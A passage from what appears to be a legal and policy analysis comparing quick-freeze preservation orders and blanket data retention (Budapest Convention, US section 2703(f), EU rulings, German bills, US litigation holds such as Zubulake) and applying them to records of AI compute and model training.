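Whether police need a separate order for each company or can use a single order for all of them can determine whether the last company's records survive. Suppose every company deletes traffic data after 30 days, and the police freeze the first company's records 15 days after the message. If each further order takes six days, they reach the second company on day 21, the third on day 27 and the fourth on day 33, after its records have been deleted. If a single order lets them reach each further company in two days, they get to the fourth on day 21. In general, if companies keep records for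 R days, the first freeze comes after L days and each later step takes s days, the nth company's records survive only if L + (n − 1)s ≤ R.

AI compute has similar chains. A developer may rent chips from a reseller, which rents them from a cloud company, which leases space in another company's building. Article 17 would cover the developer's connections to the chips but not the rental contracts, because it applies only to the transmission of communications. A compute rule could go further by requiring any company that received a freeze order to name its supplier and its customer. This requirement would not help against a developer that split a training run among unrelated providers.

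### Freezing data in another country

Investigators usually cannot enforce their own orders against data held abroad. The traditional solution is mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to obtain the evidence. In 2014, the Cybercrime Convention Committee, where the Convention's members review how the treaty works, found that responses typically took six to 24 months, which is longer than most logs are kept.

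Article 29 therefore lets a state ask for a freeze first and send the full request for disclosure later. The request for a freeze must state:

- which authority is asking;
- the offence and a brief summary of the facts;
- the data and their connection to the offence;
- any available information about who holds the data or where the computer is;
- why the freeze is necessary;
- that the state intends to request disclosure.

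The state that receives the request has few grounds for refusal. It may refuse if it considers the offence political, or if it believes that compliance would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. It cannot normally insist that the conduct be a crime in both countries, but a state that requires this for disclosure may reserve the right to refuse a freeze when it has reason to believe the condition will not be met. The reservation does not apply to offences that the Convention itself defines, such as illegal access to a computer.

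These exceptions could matter a great deal for AI. A government might regard the records of its leading AI company's chips as a matter of national security. If only a few countries criminalized training a model above some compute threshold, a state with the reservation could also refuse to freeze the evidence because its own law allowed the training. A request about model weights stolen by hacking would be harder to refuse on that ground.

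When one state freezes data at another's request, the freeze lasts at least 60 days, which gives the requesting state time to prepare its request for disclosure. If that request arrives before the freeze ends, the state holding the data must preserve it until it decides on the request.

Under Article 30, if the state freezing the data discovers that a service provider in another state helped to transmit the communication, it must quickly disclose enough traffic data to identify that provider. It may withhold the data on the same two grounds, political offences and essential interests. Article 35 requires each member to have a contact point available day and night. According to the Council of Europe, most contact points belong to police or prosecution services that specialise in cybercrime.

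### One request from suspicion to disclosure

A hypothetical case shows where records can disappear. A thief hacks into an AI company in country A, steals a model's weights and adapts the model on chips rented from a cloud provider in country B. The work lasts from day 1 to day 10, and the provider deletes each day's detailed logs 30 days later.

| Day | What happens | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
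| 1–10 | The thief adapts the model on the rented chips | Anything the provider does not record |
| 22 | The company discovers the theft and tells the police in A | Nothing yet, but the first logs will expire in nine days |
| 26 | A's contact point asks B's to freeze the logs | Records outside the request, such as those of a second account |
| 33 | B's police, who have no power to order a freeze, obtain a seizure order from a judge and secure the logs | The logs for days 1 to 3 |
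| 36 | B tells A that the thief connected through a reseller in country C | Nothing more in B |
| 41 | C freezes the records of the reseller, which also deletes logs after 30 days | All the reseller's logs of the work |
| 80 | A asks B for disclosure | Nothing, but everything if A had missed the end of the freeze, perhaps on day 93 |
| 400 | B hands over the logs | The meaning of any encrypted data, if nobody has the key |

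A obtains logs for seven of the ten days but cannot identify the thief from the reseller's logs. The reseller may still have billing records, though the thief could have given a false name. If B had been able to order a freeze within a day, all ten days of the provider's logs would have survived. Even if the gap before the freeze in C had still been eight days, the police would have reached the reseller on day 35 and saved its logs for days 6 to 10.

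Faster cooperation would not have helped if the company had discovered the theft on day 60. Both companies would have deleted all their detailed logs before anyone in A knew to ask for them. The Convention can speed up a freeze once someone suspects a crime, but it does not help anyone suspect the crime sooner.

### How members have put the powers into practice

The Council of Europe noted that preservation was an entirely new legal power for most countries. Article 16 therefore lets members "order or similarly obtain" it, such as by an ordinary search or production order. The Council recommended that they consider creating a dedicated preservation order, because the holder of the data can often act faster than the police. Country B in the invented case shows the risk of relying on older powers.

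The Convention came into force in the United Kingdom only in September 2011, according to SCL's *Data Preservation under the Convention on Cybercrime of the Council of Europe* (2011), an article from a British society for technology lawyers. The Cybercrime Convention Committee adopted its first assessment of the preservation articles in December 2012, but some members did not take part. The Council of Europe's *13th Plenary/Abridged meeting report* (2015) records that in June 2015 the committee adopted a supplementary assessment of those members and a report on what the others had done since 2012. At the same meeting, the committee took note of changes in members' data retention laws, including how Australia and Portugal monitored theirs.

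The Council of Europe reported that the committee was still seeking information from Malta and Panama that December, and that Spain was about to bring its law into line with Articles 16, 17, 29 and 30. Spain had therefore lacked powers that fully matched those articles for 14 years after the treaty was signed, though it could use other powers to secure evidence.

International requests also ran into practical problems. The Council of Europe's *18th Plenary/Meeting report* (2017) describes "ping tests" to check whether the contact points worked. Afterwards, the committee invited members' representatives to clarify responsibilities, contact details and procedures where necessary. It also adopted an opinion, with one member dissenting, on which authority may issue a cross-border preservation request. The Council of Europe's *iPROCEEDS* project produced standard request forms in several languages.

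Freezing AI compute records would require the same preparations before the first violation. The regulator would need the legal power to order a freeze, providers would need to know whose orders to follow, and foreign authorities would need a working contact. Under blanket retention, records would accumulate even if some of those arrangements were missing, but authorities would still need the arrangements to obtain the records.

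### Preservation letters in the United States

Under section 2703(f) of title 18 of the US Code, a government body can send a provider a letter requiring it to take all necessary steps to preserve records and other evidence in its possession while the government seeks a court order or other legal authority. The provider must keep the data for 90 days, and a renewed request extends this by another 90. The investigator does not need a judge's approval, and the statute does not require any particular level of suspicion.

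The United States has no general law requiring internet companies to keep traffic data, so the letter's usefulness depends on how long each company keeps its records for its own purposes. A provider might keep invoices for years for tax reasons but connection logs for only a few weeks. Investigators who ask after a few months would learn who paid for an account but not who used it on a given night.

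The letter would reach many AI compute records. The statute covers communication services and "remote computing" services, which provide storage or processing to the public through an electronic communications system. A cloud company that rents chips to anyone who pays seems to fit that definition. A data centre that serves only its developer does not appear to. To freeze its chip records, investigators would need another legal tool, such as a search warrant, a subpoena or the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

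### The European preservation order

Regulation 2023/1543 creates a European Preservation Order for criminal cases, available from 18 August 2026. An authority in one EU country can send the order directly to a service provider's office or legal representative in another. The second country's police no longer need to obtain their own order, a step that made country A lose three days of logs in the invented case.

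The regulation imposes more conditions on the issuing authority than the US statute does. A judge, court or prosecutor must issue or approve the order, which must be necessary and proportionate. The provider must preserve the data for 60 days, and the authority can extend this by 30 days. If the authority confirms within that time that it has requested the data, the provider must keep the data until it can hand them over.

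The regulation covers communication services and hosting services such as cloud storage, so a company that rents out AI chips may fall under it if data storage is a defining part of its service. But it covers only data already stored when the order arrives, and it does not create a general duty to retain data. The EU's highest court has restricted such duties in a long series of rulings.

| | Budapest Convention | US preservation letter | European Preservation Order |
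|---|---|---|---|
| Who can issue it | Any authority that national law names | Any government body | A judge, court or prosecutor, or another authority with their approval |
| Who must obey | Anyone who possesses or controls the data | Communication and remote computing providers | Communication, hosting and some other online providers active in the EU |
| How long it lasts | Up to 90 days, or at least 60 for a foreign request; renewal depends on national law | 90 days, plus 90 | 60 days, plus 30 |
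| Does it create a baseline window? | No | No | No |

### The Fourth Amendment objection

The US letter is quick partly because it requires so little of the investigator. The law professor Orin Kerr considers this unconstitutional when the letter covers the contents of an account. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *The Fourth Amendment Limits of Internet Content Preservation* (2021), Kerr argues that a provider that copies someone's messages at the government's request acts as the government's agent. The account holder loses control over the messages, because deleting the originals no longer destroys them. Kerr considers this a seizure even if nobody reads the copy.

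Kerr would keep the letters, but he argues that investigators should ordinarily have probable cause, the standard for a search warrant, or at least reasonable suspicion, before they have an account's contents preserved. They could then use a letter to hold the contents while they wrote a warrant application.

In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a similar objection. It held that the preservation requests had not meaningfully interfered with the defendant's possession of his data, because he could still use his accounts and the government could not see the data without further legal process. The court added that he had agreed to the companies' terms of use, which allowed them to honour such requests. The decision binds only federal courts in that region.

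The court and Kerr disagree about which part of ownership counts. The court focused on the defendant's ability to use his data, while Kerr focuses on the ability to decide whether the data continue to exist. Being able to delete data can be valuable to an AI developer, because each extra copy of unreleased model weights gives thieves another target. But if preservation requires probable cause, an order may come too late to save records that last only a few days, especially when the only initial sign of a violation is an odd power reading.

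Kerr's argument would also be a problem for blanket retention of content. If the government needs suspicion to have one customer's data copied, a law requiring providers to copy every customer's prompts, code and weights would seem to raise the same objection for each customer. Usage metadata is different because the provider creates it for its own business.

### Which compute records the US government could demand

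Lisa Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, applies this body of law to AI. Lu separates objective measurements, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long, from demands for the customer's data or for subjective judgements about a model. She thinks the Constitution permits a duty to report the measurements but expects serious challenges to those demands.

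For usage measurements, Lu draws on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. A cloud provider has to know how many chips a customer rents in order to run the service and send the bill. Lu argues that the doctrine may therefore limit the customer's privacy rights in those figures, but that it does not extend to content the customer has encrypted, because a customer who takes technical steps to keep the provider out retains a reasonable expectation of privacy.

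Microsoft and Amazon let cloud customers keep their own encryption keys, so the company cannot read the stored data. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the three largest cloud companies, also offer confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated part of the hardware that the cloud operator is not supposed to be able to see into. A provider with these systems could give an inspector the chip-hours of a training run without being able to identify the model.

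The US proposal on foreign cloud customers would have crossed the line Lu draws, because its reporting duty depended on a model's capabilities without explaining how to determine them. Lu points out that usage figures alone would not be enough, so a provider might have to examine the model's inputs or training data. If the provider had no business reason of its own to look, courts might treat it as a government agent and its inspection as a government search. Kerr makes a similar point about preservation letters.

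Lu also believes that the government would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech if it required providers to write decryption tools. US courts have treated computer code as expression, so an order to write it could amount to compelled speech. Courts have not tested this argument on AI compute rules, and they could decide that a tool for carrying out an order is mainly functional rather than expressive.

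If a customer encrypts a checkpoint and holds the only key, a preservation order to the cloud provider saves a file whose weights the investigator cannot read without that key. The investigator can still learn the file's size, when the customer stored it and how many chips the customer was renting at the time. But the customer can destroy the key without touching the frozen file, so a quick freeze of encrypted workload content would also have to cover the key and reach whoever holds it before the customer learned of the investigation.

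## Europe's dispute over data retention and quick freeze

The Budapest Convention of 2001 left out blanket retention because its drafters could not agree on it. Five years later, after the bombings in Madrid and London, the European Union imposed blanket retention on telephone and internet companies in all its member states. Courts have since rejected the EU law and two German ones, and German governments have proposed first quick freeze and then a combination of quick freeze and retention. The dispute has also produced figures on how often records survive until investigators ask for them, which the debate about AI compute lacks.

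### The 2006 directive and its annulment

Directive 2006/24 let each member state choose a retention period between six months and two years. According to the Agence Europe news report *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*, companies had to keep the data needed to determine each communication's source, destination, date, time, duration and type, the machine that sent it, and the location of any mobile phone involved. They did not have to keep what anyone said or wrote.

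The Court of Justice of the EU struck down the directive on 8 April 2014, in a case brought by the Irish campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and thousands of Austrians. The judges accepted that the data could help solve serious crimes. But they objected that the data, taken together, reveal where people live, where they travel and whom they know, and that the directive covered people with no connection to any crime. It also set no firm limits on who could read the data and did not require a court to approve access beforehand.

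The judges also objected to the retention period, because the directive set the same range of six to 24 months for every kind of data, regardless of its usefulness, and gave no objective criteria for choosing a period within that range. They nevertheless held that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact, because it did not cover the content of communications.

The annulment ended the EU-wide duty but not the national laws that implemented it. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that member states could not require general retention of traffic and location data under their own laws either. Several governments protested that this left their police without evidence, and in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the Court set out a list of exceptions. It applied that list to Germany two years later.

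### What *SpaceNet* forbids and what it allows

SpaceNet, an internet provider in Munich, had challenged a 2015 German law that was much milder than the directive. The law required companies to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four, and it excluded email. The German government argued that the short periods and strict security rules made the law acceptable.

The Court disagreed on 20 September 2022. It found that four weeks of someone's locations and ten weeks of their contacts are enough to draw precise conclusions about their private life, so shortening the retention period did not solve the problem. EU law therefore forbids general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. The judgment still allows governments to use five measures.

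| Measure | Conditions | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|---|
| General retention of traffic and location data | A serious, genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security; limited period; independent review | National security |
| Targeted retention | Objective criteria, such as categories of people or particular places; limited period | Serious crime and above |
| General retention of the IP addresses of people who go online | Only for as long as strictly necessary | Serious crime and above |
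| General retention of customers' identities | No particular time limit | Crime in general |
| Expedited retention | An order that a court can review; limited period | Serious crime and above |

The Court calls quick freeze "expedited retention", and the judgment applies it to traffic and location data. An order may cover people other than the suspect, including the victim, the victim's social or professional circle and people who were near the scene. Preservation can therefore begin before the police have a named suspect, as long as they reasonably suspect a serious crime.

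In an Irish case decided in April 2022, the Court limited which data a freeze can cover. Some governments had argued that if a company was already keeping everyone's data because of a threat to national security, the police should be able to use the same data against serious crime. The Court rejected this argument because it would have let the police obtain indirectly what the law forbade them to collect directly. It added that successful prosecution generally depends on all the available means of investigation, not just one. As a result, a freeze in an ordinary criminal case depends largely on what companies keep for their own business.

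IP addresses received special treatment because the police use them to identify suspects. An internet provider assigns each customer an address, the number that identifies a connection, and may give it to someone else the next day. A website or chat service records the address and the time, but only the provider's assignment log shows who was using the address then. Many customers can share one address, so the provider may also need the port number, which distinguishes their connections. Once the log is deleted, the police may be unable to identify the offender even if they have a complete record of the crime.

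The Court relaxed its position in April 2024, in a second *La Quadrature du Net* case, which concerned people who shared copyrighted files. It allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight any crime, provided that companies kept them strictly separate from other data so that nobody could assemble a profile of the user.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, proposed on 3 September 2026 to extend that reasoning to all traffic and location data. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would let a state retain all of it, within strict limits, if a "genuinely watertight separation" kept the categories apart for the whole retention period. He nevertheless considered a Belgian law of 2022 unlawful because it required no such separation and in some cases let companies decide which data to keep and for how long.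 His opinion does not bind the judges, but if they follow it, the legality of a retention law will depend more on how companies store data than on which data they keep. Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* (2026) raises the possibility that Ireland would then have to amend its own law, which controls access to the data but does not prescribe such separation.

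### Two failed German laws and a quick freeze that never passed

Germany's first retention law, in force from 2008, required six months of storage. The Federal Constitutional Court annulled it on 2 March 2010 and ordered companies to delete the data. According to the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the German computer science society, the judges regarded storage without cause as a "particularly serious interference". They objected to weak data security, loose limits on use and too little protection for the people concerned, but did not rule out six months of storage in principle. They also set lower requirements for using the data only to identify the person behind an IP address.

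The court counted it in the system's favour that the data was spread among many private companies, so the state never possessed the whole collection.

The 2015 law, which SpaceNet challenged, had hardly any practical effect. A court in Münster ruled for the company in June 2017, days before the retention duty was due to start, and the regulator suspended enforcement for all companies. The Federal Administrative Court confirmed in 2023 that the law violated EU law.

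Marco Buschmann, then justice minister and a member of the liberal FDP, published a draft law in October 2022 that would have replaced retention with quick freeze. The interior minister, Nancy Faeser of the Social Democrats, wanted companies to store IP addresses as well. In April 2024 the coalition agreed to adopt quick freeze. According to *Durchbruch im Streit um Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, on an FDP website, the plan would let a judge order a company to stop deleting a person's communications data if the police suspected a serious crime such as murder, robbery or child sexual abuse. The order would also cover new data as they arose, unlike an order under Article 16 of the Budapest Convention.

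The coalition collapsed that November, before parliament had adopted the plan. On 3 December the FDP tabled a quick freeze bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Sicherungsanordnung für Verkehrsdaten in der Strafprozessordnung* (Kuhle, Lieb and colleagues, 2024). The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had just sent parliament a rival bill that set a minimum storage period for IP addresses. Both bills lapsed with the early election of February 2025.

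### The bill of April 2026

The next government, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, combined the two rules in a bill that its cabinet adopted on 22 April 2026. The bill would make internet providers store IP address assignments for three months and would let investigators freeze other traffic data. The bill itself, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), and a law firm's summary, Gleiss Lutz's *German Government's draft bill on IP address retention in criminal proceedings* (2026), describe both parts.

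| | IP address storage | Preservation orders |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Every internet customer's | People with a personal or geographical link to a suspected crime |
| Which data | The customer's address and identifiers, the exact time of use, port numbers where needed | Who communicated with whom, when and from where |
| Period | Three months | Up to three months from the order; a court may add three more |
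| Who starts it | Nobody; storage is automatic | A prosecutor, or the prosecutor's investigators in an emergency |
| Excluded | Addresses the customer visited, locations, content | Content, and data stored under the other part |

The proposed freeze has become easier to obtain since 2024, because a judge would no longer have to approve it at the start. Prosecutors would need only "sufficient factual indications" that a relevant crime had taken place, but would have to meet a higher standard to read the data. Krempl, a journalist who analysed the ministry's earlier draft in *End of digital anonymity?*, warned that such a low threshold could give the authorities leverage over people's movements and contacts before a judge had properly weighed the case.

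Because of the exclusion in the last row, criminal investigators could not freeze an IP address log to keep it beyond three months. Usually they would not need to, since they could ask the provider for the customer's name. But if a foreign service revealed a suspect's IP address only after the long wait typical of mutual legal assistance, the German log would already be gone.

In the ministry's draft, the three months began when the customer stopped using the address. Bitkom, an association of digital companies, objected that connections often run for weeks or months without interruption, so storage could last much longer than intended. The cabinet changed the wording, and in *RegE IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) Bitkom broadly welcomed the result. A rule for AI training runs would also have to specify whether the period starts with each record or at the end of the run.

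Parliament has yet to adopt the bill. The Bundesrat supported it on 12 June 2026. Experts disagreed sharply about it at a hearing of the parliament's legal committee on 7 October, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). On 16 November, with the final vote still pending, the Pirate Party, a small party that campaigns for digital rights, published *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), which urged members to reject the bill.

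The Bundestag had already approved quick freeze for a different purpose, intelligence work. A committee amended a reform of the intelligence services to let them require telecoms companies to hold traffic data temporarily, as the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *ألمانيا توسع صلاحيات جهازي الاستخبارات الداخلية والخارجية في مراقبة بيانات الاتصالات* reported on 11 November. The services may look at the data only if their suspicion grows stronger. The Bundestag adopted the amended reform two days later by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to its *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026).

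There is still no EU-wide successor to the directive. The European Commission had said that it could propose one by mid-2026, but in July the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reported that the Commission was still assessing the responses to its consultation. No proposal appears to have followed by mid-November. Some member states want the law to set a minimum retention period that they could exceed, according to Agence Europe, and heise online's *Data Retention* reports that several want it to cover messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal.

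### What the evidence measures

The annulment of 2010 gave researchers a natural experiment, because German police lost access to retained data overnight. Criminologists at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg studied the effects for the Federal Office of Justice in 2011. They examined clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes for which the police identify a suspect, for various offences between 1987 and 2010. They also compared Germany with Switzerland, which had required six months of retention for years, and interviewed police officers, prosecutors and other practitioners.

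They found no sign that the end of retention had lowered clearance rates or that Swiss police solved systematically more crimes. Some people they interviewed did describe investigations, particularly of internet crimes, that had failed because the data were gone.

The study is good evidence against the prediction that crime-fighting would collapse, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. If police recorded 10,000 robberies, needed traffic data to solve 200 of them, and could not get it in half of those cases without retention, the clearance rate would fall by one percentage point, which could be lost in normal year-to-year variation. Counting failed requests would have measured the effect more directly, but nobody had done so systematically. The duty to retain internet data had also begun only in January 2009, 14 months before the annulment, so any benefit had little time to appear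 in the statistics.

According to figures quoted by the Pirate Party, which opposes the bill, the Federal Criminal Police Office analysed around 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse. The office calculated that it could have traced about 85% of them to a connection if providers had stored IP addresses for 14 days, and about 90% if they had stored them for 26 days.

These are two real points on the curve F, the share of violations still documented when someone asks for the records. Storing records for 14 days would make about 85 in every 100 cases traceable. Storing them for 26 days would raise that to about 90, cutting the share of untraceable cases by a third, from 15 to 10 in 100. The office's figures stop at 26 days, while the bill requires three months. The two points limit how the curve could continue over that period, but they cannot settle it.

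| Assumption about the remaining 10 in 100 | Traceable after 90 days |
|---|---|
| They are untraceable for other reasons, such as missing port numbers | 90 in 100 |
| They fall by a third each time the window nearly doubles | 96 in 100 |
| They fall by a third every 12 days | 99 in 100 |

On these assumptions, extending storage from 26 to 90 days would help trace between zero and about 5,800 of the 66,000 cases, and would make the archive of everyone's addresses about three and a half times as large. The figures therefore support some compulsory storage much more strongly than a three-month requirement.

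Both the office and the government say, with good reason, that the result does not simply transfer to other crimes. Many German investigations of abuse images start with American internet companies, which scan uploads automatically and report what they find to a clearing house that alerts the German police. Few other crimes come to light so quickly. Someone who loses money to a fake online shop, for example, may wait weeks for the goods before becoming suspicious. The figures also count connections rather than culprits, and the customer who pays for a connection may share it with a family or a hostel.

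Each side cites the evidence that suits it. eco's *After Cabinet Decision* (2026), a statement from the internet industry association that supported SpaceNet's lawsuit, cites studies showing that traffic data are often useful to investigators only for a short time, and concludes that three months of retention would bring no demonstrable benefit. The BDK, a union of police detectives, replies from experience that victims often report crimes late and that a lead often takes several weeks to firm up. These claims are compatible, since the police office's figures could be right about abuse images and the detectives right about fraud. Nobody appears to have published a comparable curve for fraud.

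### The case for each rule

The case for retention is strongest for crimes by unknown offenders. A freeze works well when the police know whose data to freeze, or at least where to look. When they have only an IP address, they need the provider's record of who was using it to identify the suspect, and providers often delete that record within days. In the Bundesrat's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Mindestspeicherung von IP-Adressen* (2024), the state governments argued that the address is often the only lead and always the first and fastest one. The interference with privacy is also modest if the log contains only IP address assignments, because without a website's own records, it shows that a customer was online but not what the customer did.

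The main argument against retention is that it is disproportionate. Storing a person's data interferes with their rights even if nobody reads it, and the government must show that each part of the interference is necessary. A freeze affects people connected to a suspected crime, whereas retention affects tens of millions of people with no such connection. Each extra week of retention prolongs the interference for all of them, but tends to solve fewer additional cases than the week before.

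The government bases the three-month period on police experience and expects that period to cover a relevant share of cases. According to the Pirate Party, Niko Härting of the German Bar Association said at the October hearing that the three months were arbitrary. Jürgen Bering of the Society for Civil Rights, which brings strategic lawsuits, asked why shorter periods, faster procedures and targeted freezes would not be enough. The government has not planned a separate evaluation of the storage duty, so the missing evidence may not be gathered. It would publish the number of preservation orders, but that number would not show how many arrived too late.

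Opponents also fear that people will find new uses for an archive once it exists. The bill would allow the police to identify a customer on an initial suspicion of any crime, without a judge, and Härting objected that this would include insults. The Constitutional Court had accepted similar conditions for IP addresses in 2010, so the objection is stronger politically than legally. Christoph Brill, legal counsel to the German Journalists' Association, warned that journalists could not be sure how a court would weigh an individual case, which could inhibit investigative reporting.

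The dispute rests on two disagreements. The first is whether a log that almost nobody will ever read harms the people in it. The ministry's draft, which Krempl analysed, classified the storage of IP addresses as an interference that is not serious, while opponents consider it a reversal of the presumption of innocence. The second is whether the state must pursue the last few percent of cases if it can. Someone who thinks it must will accept a long retention period even if extending it helps in very few additional cases.

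The figures support a pure freeze less than its supporters tend to admit. The police office's figure of 85 cases in 100 assumes that providers store everyone's address for 14 days. Under a freeze law without compulsory storage, providers would decide how long to keep addresses, which the government puts at a few days, if they keep them at all. A critic who would accept 14 days of compulsory storage but not 90 is therefore defending a short form of blanket retention. The Pirate Party avoids this inconsistency by opposing any compulsory period and accepting the resulting loss of cases.

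### From telephone customers to chip operators

European judges objected to blanket retention because it recorded the private lives of a whole population, which a log showing that a company rented 20,000 chips in March does not do. A company may legitimately want to keep the log from competitors, who could learn something from it, but this is more like keeping its accounts confidential than protecting a person's privacy. Tax authorities require every business to keep accounts for years, even when they don't suspect it of fraud.

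A duty that applied only to operators of very large clusters would also affect few people unconnected to the risk. It would resemble the targeted retention that *SpaceNet* permits, since cluster size is an objective criterion closely related to the danger. The judgments interpret rules on electronic communications and would not directly govern a register of chip-hours, so they are more a guide to the reasoning here than a legal obstacle.

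The comparison changes for workload content. A company that serves a chatbot processes the prompts of millions of people, and these may describe illnesses, marriages and political views. The 2006 directive excluded content, and the Court relied on that exclusion when it held that the essence of privacy was intact. A law that made AI companies keep everyone's prompts would therefore start from a weaker position than the directive the Court annulled. Applying the law to only a few companies would do little to strengthen its position, because the records would still contain the information of millions of people.

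Advocate General Szpunar's remedy, to keep categories of data strictly apart, would make AI verification harder. To find a training run that a developer has split among several cloud providers, an inspector must combine customer identities, billing data and dates from all of them. Separation strict enough to stop anyone from building a profile would also stop the inspector from combining these records. A possible compromise is to combine the records of corporate customers that use more than a certain amount of computing and keep all data about individuals separate.

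In 2010, the German judges saw a safeguard in telephone data being scattered among many companies. Compute records would lack this safeguard because a handful of cloud providers and AI developers would hold most of the important ones, making each archive a more valuable target. But supervision would be easier. The German government expects the federal network regulator to need about 34 additional posts, largely because there are so many internet providers. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect, though each inspection would require more expertise.

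European quick freeze also relies on the record holder having little reason to destroy evidence. An internet provider does not usually care whether the police catch one of its customers. An AI developer that trains models on its own chips holds the records and may also be the suspect, so quick freeze could fail badly for the developer even if it works tolerably for Deutsche Telekom.

An AI regulator can't take its retention period from the German figures, but it could use the same method to find one. A 26-day window captured most cases of one crime because software flagged them quickly and many offenders were careless about their IP addresses. No comparable alarm exists for a secret training run, and its owner would have lawyers and engineers who know exactly when the logs expire. Like the police office, the regulator could record how old the evidence was for each violation it discovers and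 which records were already gone. The police office had 66,000 cases, however, and the regulator would also need many to estimate how the share of violations captured changes with the retention period.

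## Litigation holds and automatic deletion in US civil cases

US civil courts routinely rely on parties to keep the evidence against themselves, because each side in a lawsuit usually holds most of the records of its own conduct. Each side must preserve that evidence for its opponent, normally without being ordered to. This is event-triggered preservation in which the record holder has to recognise the trigger itself.

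### From the first threat of a lawsuit to the hold

American companies have no general duty to keep documents in case someone sues them. Some laws require them to keep particular records, but otherwise they may delete e-mails and logs on whatever schedule they like. The duty to preserve evidence comes from court decisions and begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation. An official complaint or a letter from an opponent's lawyer normally starts it, and the company's own realisation that a lawsuit is likely can too. A court can also order preservation, as one did with OpenAI's chat logs in 2025.

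Once the duty begins, the company must suspend routine deletion of relevant records, which is called a litigation hold. In the standard account, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, New York federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2003) wrote that a company need not keep "every shred of paper", because a duty to do so would cripple large companies, which are almost always in litigation. The hold covers the "key players", the employees likely to have relevant information. It applies to relevant documents that exist when the duty begins and to those created later, but one copy of each is enough. A company can usually continue reusing backup tapes kept only for disaster recovery, unless it knows they contain key players' documents that are not available elsewhere.

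Scheindlin added a duty to supervise in the fifth written opinion in the same case, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2004). A company's lawyers must learn how it stores data, speak to the key players directly and put the relevant backup tapes somewhere safe. Sending all employees a notice and trusting them to follow it is not enough. Scheindlin thought poor communication with technical staff was one of the main reasons companies lose electronic data. For compute records, the lawyers would have to reach the engineers who set the deletion schedule for a cluster's logs, because a memo to managers would not stop the automatic deletion.

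### The missing tapes at UBS

Laura Zubulake, an equities trader at UBS, accused the bank of sex discrimination and retaliation. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, on 16 August 2001 and sued in February 2002. She maintained that the proof was in e-mails stored only on UBS's systems. UBS's lawyers told employees in August 2001 to keep everything relevant, but they did not tell the technical staff to stop reusing backup tapes until August 2002, after Zubulake had asked for e-mails stored on them.

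The one-year delay did limited damage because UBS's policy was to keep monthly backup tapes for three years. Of dozens of relevant tapes, only six and part of a seventh were missing. Three of the missing tapes should have survived under the three-year policy. The others held the e-mails of Rose Tong, a human resources employee in Hong Kong, where the policy required staff to keep tapes for only one month, a period that gave little protection against a late hold.

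Scheindlin ruled that the duty to preserve evidence began in April 2001, four months before the official complaint. Employees had labelled e-mails about Zubulake as confidential legal correspondence though no lawyer had received them, and her supervisor, Matthew Chapin, admitted that a lawsuit had been "in the back of my head". Scheindlin held that any avoidable loss after that date was at least negligent, and that the loss of Tong's tapes was grossly negligent or worse.

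Zubulake asked for an adverse inference, an instruction telling the jury that it may assume the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Negligence was enough fault for this instruction in New York's federal courts at the time, but Scheindlin refused it because Zubulake had not shown that the missing e-mails would probably have supported her case. The 68 recovered e-mails that Zubulake considered most relevant showed that Chapin disliked her, but not that her sex was the reason. Most of the e-mails on Tong's missing August tape were also on her September tape. Scheindlin ordered UBS only to pay for Zubulake's lawyers to question four witnesses again.

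That second round of questioning revealed that employees had deleted more e-mails than Zubulake knew about, and that UBS still had other e-mails on its computers that it had never given her. Some of the deleted messages turned up on backup tapes. At least one was permanently lost, and Zubulake knew of it only because other messages referred to it. Tong's September tape was also lost, although her October tape should have held most of the same messages.

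An e-mail on Tong's computer showed that a senior human resources employee had acknowledged Zubulake's complaint at 11:06 one morning in August 2001. About three hours later, he wrote to Tong that a manager wanted to "exit her asap". He had testified that he did not know about the complaint when he spoke to the manager.

In 2004, Scheindlin found that UBS employees had wilfully deleted e-mails, against explicit instructions. She therefore presumed the lost messages were relevant and decided to give the jury the adverse inference instruction. According to *Zubulake V* (2004), a summary on a legal website, UBS also had to reimburse Zubulake for the cost of the motion and pay for any depositions that its late production of e-mails made necessary. The jury awarded her about $29 million in 2005, though nobody can say how much the instruction contributed.

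### How Rule 37(e) sorts the cases

Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about whether negligence could justify an adverse inference. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists five that had accepted it in at least some circumstances. Many companies kept far more data than they needed because they feared the strictest judges. In December 2015, an amendment to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set a single standard for lost electronic data in all federal courts. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that the rule keeps the duty to preserve as judges had defined it and governs only what a court may do after data is lost.

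| What the court must decide | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the party have a duty to preserve the data when it lost them? | No sanction under the rule | Go on |
| Did it lose them because it failed to take reasonable steps? | No sanction under the rule | Go on |
| Is it impossible to restore or replace the data through further discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial)? | The court can order that discovery, and nothing more | Go on to both remaining rows |
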